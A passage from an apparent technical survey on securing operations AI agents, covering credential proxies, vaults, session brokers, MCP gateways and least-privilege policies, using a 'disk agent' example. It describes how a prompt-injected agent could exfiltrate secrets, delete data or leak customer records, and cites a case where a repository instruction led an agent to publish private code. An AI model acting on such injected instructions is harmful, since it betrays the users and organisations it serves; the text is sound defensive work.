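The 3.1 percent is probably an undercount for SkillsMP, because the code analysis didn't follow secrets from one variable to another and the keyword search discarded about half the sample at the start. The figure is less applicable to tools that an operations team writes for itself, since the marketplace includes many personal scripts that nobody reviewed. Chen and colleagues also found signs of AI-assisted programming in 72 percent of the cases of hardcoded secrets. They suggest that coding assistants spread the practice, but they give no figure for skills without leaks, where the share might be just as high.

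After the researchers reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6 percent of the cases with secrets in the code, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects. The owner of a leaked key therefore has to revoke it, because deleting it from the original file leaves it in the copies.

### Hiding a secret from the model or from the whole agent

A designer can hide a secret from the model but leave it available to the program that runs the model's tool calls. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* describes one web agent that works this way, the open-source Skyvern, which recognises one-time passcodes by their format, replaces them with placeholders before the text goes to the model, and restores the real values in the login form. The same survey found no credential management in the three coding agents it examined. It also reports that in many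 frameworks, developers are told to put API keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to any other program it starts.

Xia and Park built a more thorough version. Their software sits between the agent and the model provider and replaces each secret it detects with a fake one in the same format, so that commands still look valid. It does something similar with file paths and names, and restores the real values when a tool runs. In a test with 852 planted credentials, none reached the provider. With simpler placeholders, 23.5 percent leaked, because parts of a secret appeared separately or inside longer strings.

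On 200 tasks, four models completed between 93.5 and 100 percent with the original text, but only 2.5 percent when generic labels replaced all sensitive values. Much of that drop probably comes from the file paths, since an agent can't open a file whose name it sees only as "PATH". With realistic substitutes, the models completed between 89.5 and 100 percent. The secrets and tasks were largely artificial, though, and Xia and Park don't claim that their detector finds every sensitive value.

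Filtering is a sensible backstop for secrets that turn up unexpectedly, as in the `ps` listing, but it is a weak main defence for an operations agent. If the disk agent's program holds the database password, a manipulated agent can write a script that reads it and sends it to an outside server without showing it to the model. Preventing that means keeping the secret out of the agent's program as well.

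### Handing over, issuing briefly or adding in transit

An organisation can give an agent a stored secret, create a temporary one for it, or have a separate program log in on the agent's behalf.

HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets* describes the temporary kind. Vault creates a credential on request and attaches a lease, a period after which it stops working. For the orders database, Vault might run two commands like these, using the database's own user system:

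```
CREATE ROLE disk_agent_0214 LOGIN PASSWORD '(random)'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-11-12 02:25+00';
GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON order_archive TO disk_agent_0214;
```

The agent receives the new name and password and connects to the database directly. When the lease ends, Vault removes the account. Each job gets its own user name, which helps investigators, and a password found in a log the next day no longer works. But the agent still has a working password for eleven minutes, long enough for a manipulated agent to send it elsewhere. Vault also needs a database account that can create, change and delete other users. HashiCorp recommends creating one specifically for Vault. An attacker who takes over this account can grant any access that it can.

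The agent sends a request without the secret, and a proxy adds the secret before forwarding the request to the target system.

| | Stored secret handed over | Short-lived secret issued | Secret added by a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | The account's password | A password for a temporary account | A connection to the proxy |
| What a copied transcript is worth to an outsider | Access until the next rotation | Access until the lease ends | No access to the target system |
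| What a manipulated agent can do | Use the account or give the password away | The same, until the lease ends | Send any request that the proxy accepts |
| Where an attacker would aim | Any place with a copy | The vault's account for creating users | The proxy and the vault behind it |

Only the proxy keeps the secret from the agent entirely, so it is the best choice where the target system allows it. The proxy can also use temporary credentials, requesting a short-lived password for each connection and discarding it afterward, which limits the damage if somebody breaks into the proxy.

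Concentrating secrets in a shared store is a drawback because one intrusion can expose many customers at once. Kenney and colleagues recall that in June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their applications, and advised them to replace the affected ones.

### One request through the proxy

Suppose the shop relaxes its rule and lets the disk agent enlarge the database disk, up to a fixed size. The cloud provider accepts such requests over the web and expects an API key with each one. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype that handles this kind of call. In a similar design, the request would go through these steps:

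1. The agent sends the proxy a request over a local connection. It names the operation and the new size and includes no key.
2. The proxy asks the operating system which program opened the connection. The agent can't simply claim to be another program.
3. The proxy compares the request with the agent's permission, including the method, the destination and the path. It rejects any request in which the agent has supplied its own login header.
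4. It checks the body against a fixed format. A request to enlarge the disk may contain a size within the limit and nothing else.
5. It gets the key from the vault and adds it to the request.
6. It opens its own encrypted connection to the provider, verifies that it has reached the right server, and sends the request.
7. It removes any credentials from the reply, passes the rest to the agent, and records the request and the decision without the key.

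The request changes like this between the first step and the sixth:

```
From the agent to the proxy:
  POST /cloud-disks/orders-db/resize
  {"new_size_gb": 550}

From the proxy to the cloud provider:
  POST https://disks.cloud.example/v1/orders-db/resize
  Authorization: Bearer (key from the vault)
  {"new_size_gb": 550}
```

A proxy has to check each request before adding the key. If it added the key to any outgoing request, a manipulated agent could address a request to the attacker's server and the proxy would deliver the key there. For this reason, Jin and colleagues tie each permission to a particular host and path. Their broker also gives the agent a handle that works only in that agent's session. To prevent anyone from copying an old request and sending it again, the broker checks a sequence number, a random value and the time, and rejects repeated messages.

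Some cloud providers require a signature over the whole request instead of a key in a header. The proxy has to calculate the signature after making its other changes, since any later change would invalidate it.

Databases need a different procedure. A PostgreSQL client uses its password only to log in when the connection opens, not for each query. The proxy can log in itself, then pass queries and results between the agent and the database. This hides the password from the agent but doesn't stop bad queries. To stop those, the proxy has to read the SQL, or the database account needs narrow permissions.

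For the Linux host, Jin and colleagues have the broker run the remote command. The broker accepts only approved hosts, users and command patterns, limits the number of arguments and the amount of output, and compares the host's key with a stored copy before connecting. An organisation could instead let the agent use a signing service that holds the SSH key and answers login challenges. The key would never leave the service, but the agent could log in to every host that accepts it, which the broker design avoids.

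Their design assumes that the attacker has no root access to the machine running the broker. The disk agent may well need root on the orders host to clean up old logs, and a root user can read the memory of any program there. The shop should therefore run the proxy on a different machine.

### Two tests and a deployment

Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested the company's own proxy of this kind, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. Code that an agent runs can read only the names of its connectors, which are stored records for outside services. Each record contains a secret and the one address that should receive it.

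The first experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The second used GitHub, where developers store and share code. In each, a fixed set of probes ran inside the product's sandbox and looked for the secret. The researchers wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand.

The call to GitHub returned the account's identity, although the code had supplied no credential. Without that success, the other results would mean little, because a sandbox with no network access would also leak nothing. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables looked like a secret, and none of 12 common credential files existed. Three public services that echo back what they receive returned no login header. OpenAI's service, an unrelated destination, responded that the caller hadn't authenticated. Requests to the internal addresses where Amazon's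 and Google's clouds provide credentials timed out.

All 16 probes, in seven control domains, gave the expected security result, but the FRED connector didn't work. Whoever configured it had set the product to send the key in a header, but FRED expects it as a parameter in the web address, so the service replied that the key was missing. The researchers scored whether a connector works separately from whether it protects its secret, so this failure doesn't count against the 16. It was harmless here, but on the orders host at two in the morning, a badly configured connector would leave the disk filling up, and a hurried administrator might well paste the key into the agent's instructions instead.

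Kenney and colleagues call their study small and say it can't support any estimate of how often such a system fails. It shows that the mechanism worked for one connector in non-adversarial conditions. They didn't test prompt injections or redirects. Redirects matter because an approved server can redirect a request to another address, and a poorly designed proxy might send the key there.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a larger setting, with nine agents at a healthcare technology company where Maiti is an executive. An audit on 11 March 2026 produced four high-severity findings. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 API keys, including one for GitHub. On two machines, every local user could read the configuration file that held the agent's credentials. Another start-up file contained a key for Amazon's model service. The company fixed all four the same day, but four less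 severe findings about credentials in scattered settings files remained open.

Maiti's remedy is a sidecar, a proxy that runs in a separate container beside each agent. For example, when the agent sends a model request to a local address, the sidecar adds the key and forwards the request to the model provider. It also limits the rate, size and destination of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the sidecar but can't read the keys.

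The abstract describes this architecture as deployed, but Maiti later lists the sidecars as part of the system the company was still migrating to. The newest machines he documents keep credentials in files with restricted permissions. The audit is therefore good evidence of how keys accumulate around working agents, but it does not measure how well the sidecars perform.

His network rules allow the agents that audit security to reach the internal address where Google's cloud gives out credentials. Unless the company restricts what that address returns, such an agent can get a cloud token without going through its sidecar. Kenney and colleagues checked for this route, and anyone installing a proxy should do the same.

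### The first credential

A vault must verify who is asking before it releases a secret. If the agent logs in with a stored key, that key also needs protecting, and moving it to a second vault means the agent needs another credential to log in there. Engineers often call this first credential "secret zero".

A program needs no stored key to obtain a SPIFFE identity. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault accepts this identity directly and returns a token for retrieving secrets. The program can therefore log in to the vault without a stored key, but the organisation still has to trust the cloud provider that vouches for the machine and the staff who register the program. If the agent logs in itself, it receives a token that can retrieve other secrets. It is safer for the proxy to log in with its own identity and check the agent's identity separately.

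A vault shouldn't release a secret based on identity alone. The disk agent may run for months and renew its certificate every hour, including on nights when no disk is filling. If the certificate were enough to release the secret, an injected instruction could use the database on any of those nights. *Sovereign Execution Broker* states that workload identity establishes which program is running but doesn't evaluate what it intends to do.

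*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes two credentials with separate lifetimes. A certificate identifies the agent instance, and a short-lived token authorises one class of action. The design also ties the token to a measurement of the agent's protected hardware environment, so that another program on the same machine can't reuse it. The shop could apply the same idea more simply. Its proxy would accept the disk agent's certificate as proof of identity, then check for an open disk alert and a valid token from Huber before using the database password. Once the alert closes, the proxy would stop using the password for the agent, even though the agent's certificate remains valid.

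### Misuse without a stolen secret

None of this protects the orders table from a manipulated agent that has permission to empty it, because the proxy supplies the login for a harmful command just as it would for a proper clean-up. Kenney and colleagues score each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, up to a maximum of 25. With their vault in place, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because hiding a key does not remove its write access. The scores are the researchers' judgement of their own product, but the difference between the two reductions follows from how a proxy works.

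An approved connection can also leak data. Suppose the disk agent has a GitHub connector so that it can report faults in the clean-up scripts. An injected instruction could make the agent copy customers' addresses from the database into a public fault report. The proxy would still add the key, because the agent and destination are permitted and the request is correctly formed.

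## Session brokers between agents and target systems

An organisation can use a session broker to limit what an agent does once it is logged in. The broker opens the connection to the target system on the agent's behalf, applies policy to the traffic, and can record or end the session. How precisely the broker can limit the agent depends on how much of the traffic it can interpret.

### One SSH session through a broker

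SSH encrypts traffic all the way from client to server, so a machine that merely passes it along can't read it. A broker that applies rules to the contents has to accept one connection from the agent and make another to the host:

```
disk agent  --- SSH --->  broker  --- SSH --->  orders host
```

Teleport, a company that sells access software for servers and databases, documents a recording proxy that works this way. With a similar broker, the disk agent's session would go through these steps:

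1. The agent connects to the broker and proves its identity with its short-lived certificate. The broker presents a certificate for the orders host, signed by an authority that the agent's SSH software trusts.
2. The broker checks whether this agent, acting for Huber, may use the requested account on the orders host at this time.
3. The broker connects to the host, verifies the host's own certificate, and logs in with a certificate or a secret from the vault.
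4. The broker decrypts what arrives from each side, applies its rules, and encrypts it again for the other. SSH carries terminals, single commands, file transfers and forwarded network connections in separate channels, so the broker can allow single commands and refuse the rest.
5. When the agent disconnects or the time limit expires, the broker closes both connections. Programs that the agent started may keep running on the host, so administrators should configure the host to end them too.

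The host's log shows a login from the broker's address, so an auditor can't tell from that log which agent logged in unless the certificate in step 3 contains the agent's name.

Agents also tend to use SSH differently from people. An administrator types in a terminal, and the broker receives every keystroke and correction. An agent usually sends one complete command per request, which the broker can check as a unit. But the command is still a line of text, and its meaning depends on how the host's shell interprets it.

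### What the broker can read in each protocol

Some protocols state the operation and its object in separate fields, and a broker can write much narrower rules for them.

| Traffic | What the broker receives | A rule it could enforce for the disk agent |
|---|---|---|
| SSH command | A line of text | Only this host, this account and no file transfers |
| Database query | An SQL statement | Delete from `order_archive` and no other table |
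| Cloud request | Operation, resource and parameters | Enlarge this disk to at most 600 GB |
| MCP tool call | Tool name and named arguments | Call this tool with at most 50,000 rows |
| Remote desktop | Screen images, mouse movements and keystrokes | Only this machine, with no shared clipboard |

A broker that parses SQL can identify the tables a statement names, but not how many rows the statement will affect or what other changes it will trigger. For example, an agent's statement to delete an order names only the orders table, even if the database automatically deletes the order's invoice lines too.

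Cloud requests are easier to check, and the checks are often more precise than the provider's basic permissions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. Its role permissions can let an agent change how many copies of an application run, but they can't allow every number except zero. A separate admission rule can block zero because it examines the content of the request.

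An MCP tool call is similarly explicit. Leaving out some routine fields, a call from the disk agent might look like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: delete_archive_rows

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_archive_rows",
            "arguments": {"older_than": "2019-11-12",
                          "max_rows": 50000}}}
```

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made the two `Mcp-` headers mandatory for calls over the web (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP gateway, which brokers tool calls, can now apply a rule about a tool without reading the request body. Servers must reject a call whose headers and body do not match. The arguments are in the body, so the gateway must still read it to enforce a row limit, unless the tool's designer uses a new option, listed in the Model Context Protocol changelog, to copy chosen arguments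 into headers.

A badly designed tool does little to simplify the gateway's checks. If the shop offers the agent a tool called `run_sql` whose only argument is the query, the gateway receives free text and still has to interpret SQL. With `delete_archive_rows`, it only has to check a date and a number.

Jin and colleagues use command patterns to narrow SSH in the same way. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system in which agents can't open network connections. Instead, they call functions such as `FetchJSON` or `SendMessage`, and a gateway handles SSH, web requests and encryption for them. The gateway therefore receives only structured messages, but somebody has to write a function for every kind of job, including unusual ones that come up overnight.

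PAM vendors have started to sell MCP gateways. Ping Identity's *What is Agent Privilege?* (2026) describes one for coding assistants on employees' own computers. The gateway grants access for a limited time, inserts credentials and applies policy to individual tools. It also distinguishes the person's actions from the assistant's, which matters because the assistant has no credential of its own.

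Graphical desktops are the hardest to control because the broker receives only the position of a click, such as 640 pixels across and 412 down, and not the fact that the button there deletes a disk. Software could try to read the button from the image, but it would make some errors. A browser is easier to control if the broker handles its web requests instead of a picture of its window, since a request has an address and often named form fields. Where a cloud provider offers both a web console and a programming interface, the disk agent should use the programming interface.

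### Why command text can't establish the effect

Administrators have long used lists of permitted or forbidden commands to control SSH access more precisely. Allowing a user to run "all but a few" commands "rarely works as intended", according to the manual that the Linux distribution CentOS shipped with `sudo`, a program that lets users run commands with another account's rights.

Agents have brought back the practice of listing forbidden commands. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen, 2026) tested 1,731 such lists from GitHub, containing 13,332 rules in total. The study describes the lists as fragile because they fail to block operations that their users expect them to block. The list that ships with one widely used agent also had gaps.

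Longer lists won't solve this, because the effect of a command isn't fully contained in its text. *ParseGap* (2026) defines the effect as depending on both the command *s* and the state σ in which it runs:

effect = Eff(*s*, σ), where σ = (*W*, *F*, *E*)

*W* is the agent's workspace, *F* is the rest of the file system, and *E* is the set of environment settings the command inherits. A broker in the network has *s* but usually not σ. For example, the files that `gzip archive/*.log` compresses depend on the agent's current directory and on which files match when the command runs. They might be old text logs or files that an application still needs.

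Anthropic acknowledges this limit in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. It calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile" and says a rule forbidding a command isn't a security boundary around the program. It recommends a sandbox enforced by the operating system for limits that don't depend on the command's text. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, explains that rules on a tool call don't govern the processes the call starts.

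Command rules are still useful because they catch mistakes and can alert someone to a strange request, but the target system must also enforce its own permissions. The disk agent should log in to the orders host under an ordinary account that can't write to the directory containing the database's transaction log. Linux checks that permission when a program tries to change the directory, however the agent phrased the command. Systems behind an MCP gateway must also keep their own checks. *Bounded Agents* describes its gateway as an addition to those systems' authorisation.

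### The condition for any broker to work

A broker controls only the traffic that passes through it, so the agent must have no other network route to the target. The target should also reject any credential that didn't come through the broker.

The shop's orders host therefore accepts SSH connections only from the broker, and the database accepts connections only from its gateway. The agent's machine also needs limits on what it can connect to. In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent can reach the gateway, the model provider and the service that looks up network names, but not the Kubernetes control interface.

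A cloud provider's interface is usually on the public internet, where an organization can't put a firewall in front of it. So the organization has to set its cloud account's access rules to reject changes from any identity except the broker's.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three protections against tools that might bypass its gateway. The weakest is a program that checks the agent's configuration and reports a failure if the agent has built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger one is an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is to keep all secrets on the gateway, so that a tool running elsewhere has none to use. Combining the last two would be sensible, because a mistake in one is then less likely to expose the target system.

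Rules on the target system add another layer of control. The Kubernetes admission rule in Podala Narasimha's design applies to requests from an agent's account whether or not they came through the gateway. The paper reports no measurements, so the design still needs testing. An organisation can test its own version by trying to connect directly from the agent's machine to each target. Every attempt should fail, and the test is worth repeating after each network change.

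### What counts as one session

When Huber opens a terminal on the orders host and closes it half an hour later, the session is easy to identify. The disk agent's sessions are harder to identify because it may run for months, hold six database connections at once and start sub-agents that finish in seconds.

Network connections don't reliably show where an agent's sessions begin and end. Database software often keeps a pool of open connections and lends them to whichever job needs one, so one connection can carry queries for several jobs. Web requests may have no lasting connection. Teleport groups the requests to a web application into five-minute blocks, so a single job can span several blocks.

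Earlier versions of MCP offered a partial way to connect an agent's calls. A server could issue a session identifier, which the agent's software then repeated with every call. The July 2026 version removed this identifier, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which is responsible for the protocol, confirms that each request must now carry its own context. A server that needs to connect several calls can issue a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The Tasks extension provides a similar handle for a single long-running call. These handles help a server keep track of its own work, but they don't identify the whole job, and a model can pass back the wrong one.

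It is more practical to keep sessions narrow and link them than to treat the agent's entire running time as one session. With a single session, a four-hour limit would cut off some jobs midway, and the recording would mix separate incidents, such as a full disk tonight and another next week. The broker should start a new session whenever the identity, target or authorisation changes, and whenever the time limit expires. A sub-agent with its own identity gets its own session, even if it works on the same host at the same time as its parent agent.

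### A task identifier

The sessions of one job need a shared task identifier. The system that opens the job should create it before the agent starts. The token server can then write it into every token it issues for the job, including those for sub-agents, and each broker can copy it from the token into its records. For the full disk, the result might look like this:

| Task | Session | Start | Identity | Target | Parent session |
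|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `disk-1112-41c9` | `s-101` | 02:03 | Disk agent | Linux host | None |
| `disk-1112-41c9` | `s-102` | 02:06 | Log sub-agent | Linux host | `s-101` |
| `disk-1112-41c9` | `s-103` | 02:10 | Disk agent | Orders database | None |
| `disk-1112-41c9` | `s-104` | 02:18 | Disk agent | Cloud account | None |

An investigator who starts from the deletion at 02:14 can find the other three sessions with one search. The task ends when the alert closes, even though the agent's program keeps running.

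Engineers already use similar identifiers to trace faults. The new MCP version standardizes the names of three fields, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, so that one trace can follow a call from the agent's software through the MCP server to the systems behind it. The `baggage` field could carry the task identifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that without a central gateway to assign and pass on such identifiers, nobody can tell which of several agents caused a harmful result. The trace fields are suitable for finding related records, but because they are unsigned, access decisions should use the identifier in the signed token instead.

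The identifier also lets brokers apply limits to a whole task. If each call may delete 50,000 rows, an agent that makes five calls at once can delete 250,000. A per-task limit would count the deletions from all five calls together, provided the brokers share a running total. With a shared history, they could also detect harmful sequences of actions that span several sessions.

Legitimate connections can be refused when too many are opened at once. Teleport warns that OpenSSH, the usual SSH server on Linux, starts refusing some new connections once ten are waiting to log in, and refuses all of them at 100. An agent that starts a dozen sub-agents at once might reach the lower limit, and if they all retry immediately, they will make the congestion worse. The broker should queue their connections, or an administrator can raise the limit.

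### The Sovereign Execution Broker

A broker still has to decide whether a permitted kind of change is the right one tonight. *Sovereign Execution Broker*, which Jun He and Deying Yu of OpenKedge.io wrote in June 2026, separates that decision from the execution. If the disk agent wanted to enlarge the orders disk from 500 to 550 GB, their design would work like this:

1. The agent proposes the change. It has no credential that could make it.
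2. An admission service checks the proposal against policy. If it approves, it writes a contract that fixes the operation, the disk, the new size, any further limits and a risk level.
3. The admission service signs a certificate containing the contract, the disk's current state, a period of validity and a number that works only once.
4. The agent's software sends the certificate and the request to the broker, which checks both.
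5. The broker marks the number as used, obtains a temporary credential for this operation on this disk, and makes the change.
6. The broker signs a record of the outcome. If a check failed, it signs a record of the refusal instead.

The broker verifies the signature and compares the request with the contract. It also confirms that the certificate hasn't expired, that nobody has revoked it, that the policy hasn't changed since approval and that the one-time number is unused. It refuses any contract whose limits neither the target nor the broker's own proxy can enforce. Finally, it checks whether the target has changed since approval:

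distance(*P*(*E*), *P*(*S*)) ≤ ε

*E* is the recorded state at approval and *S* is the state now. *P* selects the facts that matter for this contract, and ε is the amount of change the policy allows. If Huber has enlarged the disk to 600 GB since approval, the size no longer matches and the broker refuses the request. *P* and ε need to be chosen carefully. With ε set to zero, the prototype also refused requests after somebody had edited a description or a tag, and it rejected 4.2 percent of requests in a simulated workload.

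The temporary credential is less closely tied to one change than the design suggests. Amazon's cloud, AWS, issues such credentials for at least 15 minutes, although the change takes a fraction of a second. AWS permissions can restrict the credential to one operation on one resource, but not always to one value, such as a particular network port. When they can't, the broker sends the request through its own proxy, which checks the value. The prototype asked Kubernetes for tokens that last 60 seconds. Kubernetes normally rejects requests for such tokens if they would last less than ten minutes, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

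### Measured overhead and untested assumptions

He and Yu ran three copies of the broker on AWS and timed 5,000 requests for each set-up, one at a time. The Kubernetes test changed a running application, and the AWS test changed a firewall rule.

| | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct change without the broker, median | 12.5 ms | 85.0 ms |
| Time added by the broker, median | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
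| Time added by the broker, 99th percentile | 47.1 ms | 284.1 ms |
| Part of the median spent checking the target's state | 12.1 ms | 85.3 ms |
| Part of the median spent creating the credential | 12.1 ms | 46.7 ms |
| Highest throughput in a separate test | 820 requests per second | 240 requests per second |

The paper's conclusion gives the AWS overhead as 195 ms instead of 136.9 ms. Its text also gives 105.2 ms for creating an AWS credential, while the tables give 46.7 ms. Using the higher figure raises the total to 195.4 ms, so the text probably keeps numbers from an earlier measurement. Either overhead is small for an operations agent. If the disk agent takes five seconds per step, 136.9 ms adds less than 3 percent.

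These times exclude the admission service's safety check of the proposal. That check may well take longer than everything the broker does, particularly if several validators have to agree.

In the security tests, the broker blocked all 1,000 attempts in each of nine scenarios, including reused certificates, altered requests and outdated policies. Each scenario matches a check in the code, so the result shows that the checks work but provides little evidence of how the broker would handle attacks nobody anticipated. Certificate revocations took effect after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most, because each copy of the broker polls for updates every five seconds.

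The paper also offers a proof sketch that an agent can't change production systems without a valid certificate. The sketch assumes that the targets reject every identity except the broker's and that no agent holds a credential of its own. Those are the hardest conditions to achieve in a real company. The sketch also relies on the signing keys, the revocation service, the broker's database and the cloud provider's access system. None of the tests examined whether an organisation could establish and maintain these conditions across hundreds of accounts. If the admission service approves a harmful proposal, the broker will carry it out exactly as written.

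### When the broker fails

He and Yu call the broker a single point of failure because an outage stops every change that agents make. An outage in a connected service can also stop agents. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* denies any action it can't record, and Teleport offers a recording mode that ends the session when it can't save an event. Refusing to act is the right default for an agent that can delete data, but a fault in the log store can then prevent the agent from clearing a disk that is filling up.

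The broker should therefore not depend on the systems it helps to repair. If the shop kept the broker's records in a database on the orders host, a full disk there would also stop the agent from fixing the problem. Huber needs an emergency route that works without the broker, requires separate credentials that no agent can obtain, and triggers an alert whenever somebody uses it.

If a failure interrupts a change, the agent may not know whether the change happened. The broker in He and Yu's prototype sends the target a unique value with each change and can later look up whether the target has processed that value. They simulated 50 crashes. No change occurred in the 25 that came before the call to the target. In the other 25, the broker recorded the correct outcome and did not repeat any change. With targets that offer no such lookup, the agent has to apply for approval again.

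MCP calls need similar care because, under the new version, a client that loses its connection during a call must send the request again as a new one. If both requests run, "add 50 GB" adds 100 GB to the disk, while "set the disk to 550 GB" has the same result as running it once. Tools for agents should therefore have requests specify the desired end state wherever possible.

A broker also concentrates authority, so an intruder who controls it may be able to use every account it can reach. Teleport considers its recording proxy less secure than recording on the host, partly because the proxy holds decrypted traffic and client keys in memory. Without a broker, though, the same authority tends to be scattered among agents, in start-up files and settings that few people check. One well-guarded machine is easier to defend than dozens of such files and settings, so a broker is usually worth the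 risk for agents that change production systems.

The shop can reduce the damage from a break-in by running separate brokers for the database and the cloud account. It can also set limits that the brokers cannot change. The disk agent never needs to delete the orders disk, so the cloud account should block that operation even when the broker requests it.

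## Least privilege when the agent's steps are not known in advance

It is easy to block an operation that no repair needs, such as deleting the orders disk, but harder to decide what to allow, because the disk agent finds out what is filling the disk only while it is working.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): every program and user should work with only the privileges necessary to complete the job. Applying the principle requires knowing what the job involves, but an agent, unlike a script, has no fixed list of steps that would show this.

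Written instructions don't determine an agent's steps either. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls, depending on the model, the task and the context. The permissions an agent needs also depend on the plan it chooses. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from company records. It can process the records itself or send them to a hosted service. Both plans produce the report, but the second requires permission to disclose the records to someone else.

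### Excess privilege in the orders database

Excess privilege is the set of permissions an agent has been granted minus those its task needs. With *G* for the granted permissions and *N* for the needed ones:

excess = *G* \ *N*

The opposite difference, *N* \ *G*, is the shortfall, which is the set of permissions the task needs but the agent lacks. The agent fails at the task without them.

Suppose the shop gives the disk agent the same database role as its human administrators. The table compares that role with two possible repairs.

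| Permission in the role | Needed to delete old archive rows | Needed to compress logs on the host |
|---|---|---|
| View table sizes | Yes | Yes |
| Read `order_archive` | Yes | No |
| Delete from `order_archive` | Yes | No |
| Read `orders` | No | No |
| Delete from `orders` | No | No |
| Read `customers` | No | No |
| Change `customers` | No | No |
| Give other users access | No | No |

If the agent deletes archive rows, it needs three of the eight permissions, so five are excess. If it compresses logs, it needs only permission to read the table sizes, to rule out the database as the cause, so seven are excess. The shop can't know on Monday how many permissions will be excess on Thursday.

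A plain count gives reading the customer table the same weight as granting other users access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The whole role then totals 22, of which 17 is excess when the agent deletes rows and 21 when it compresses logs. Removing the right to grant access cuts the excess by 9 in both cases and affects neither repair, so the shop should remove that right first.

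The calculation also depends on how finely the shop divides its permissions. "Delete from `order_archive`" counts as needed, but it covers every row, and the agent needs to delete only those older than seven years. The design of the shop's tools matters too. An agent that writes its own SQL must be able to read the archive, because the deletion has to check each row's date. If the agent instead calls a tool such as `delete_archive_rows`, the tool checks the dates and can return only a row count, so the agent doesn't need to read the table.

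### How agents end up with too much

Excess privilege was common before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev et al., 2022) for the finding that 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. It also cites a 2023 Microsoft report, which found that identities in several clouds used only 1 percent of their permissions.

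Its main example is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a classic access token, which covers every repository its user can reach. The assistant then has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. The paper takes these numbers from the tool definitions in version 1.11.0 of GitHub's own MCP server, released on 25 August 2026. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. The other 38 or so tools and access to all the other repositories are excess.

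Attackers can exploit an agent's excess permissions. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs reported in May 2025 that a malicious instruction in a public repository could make an agent read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might concern a different repository. A user who has to create a new token each time will soon go back to a broad one.

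Companies do something similar, but more slowly. Microsoft's post *Least privilege for AI agents* (16 July 2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its job seems to involve only reading. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants write access more widely than intended instead of redesigning the role, and rarely reviews the decision. Microsoft also warns that an agent's access to email, files, tickets and code can look harmless in each system but together exceed what anybody approved.

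### Limits at four levels

An organisation can reduce excess privilege by limiting the tools an agent is shown, the arguments it may use, the resources it can reach, and where it may send data.

| Level | A rule for the disk agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Offer `table_sizes` and `delete_archive_rows`, but not `run_sql` | The agent calls a permitted tool with harmful values |
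| Arguments | Delete only rows older than seven years, at most 50,000 per call | The tool changes more than its arguments suggest |
| Reachable resources | Let the database account delete from `order_archive` and no other table | The agent passes on data it may legitimately read |
| Data flow | Keep customer records out of public fault reports | Somebody labels the data wrongly |

Hiding a tool is easy and prevents some bad choices by the model, but it doesn't withdraw any permission. An agent that can also run shell commands and holds a working credential may still reach the same service. Rules on a tool's arguments are more precise, but they depend on what the tool actually does with the values. Limits on resources don't depend on the tool's behavior, because the target system itself applies them.

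Only controls at the data-flow level deal with what happens after a permitted read. One such system, FIDES, labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness and tracks the labels through the agent's steps, but somebody has to label each data source first. In another, CaMeL, the agent derives its program from the user's request, so text from outside can't change which steps run. This suits requests whose steps are clear from the start, but it fits the disk agent less well because that agent has to read logs before it can choose a repair.

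### Progent and rules that change during the task

Progent works mainly at the level of arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a checking program between the agent and its tools. The program compares every tool call with a policy made of rules. In simplified form, a policy for the disk agent might contain:

```
allow   table_sizes
allow   delete_archive_rows   when older_than <= 2019-11-12
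                              and max_rows <= 50000
forbid  drop_table
```

Progent applies the `forbid` rules first and blocks any call that no rule matches. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error that explains the refusal. By default it returns the error with a reminder of the user's task, so the agent can try another way.

Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request. In the version of May 2026, a language model drafts it and revises it as the agent learns more:

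1. Before the agent reads any outside material, the model drafts a policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy may need a change. It doesn't see the tool's result at this point, so instructions hidden in the result can't sway the decision.
3. If a change seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that proves or refutes logical statements, compares the new policy with the old one.

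Write *A*(*P*) for all the tool calls that a policy *P* allows. The solver checks whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

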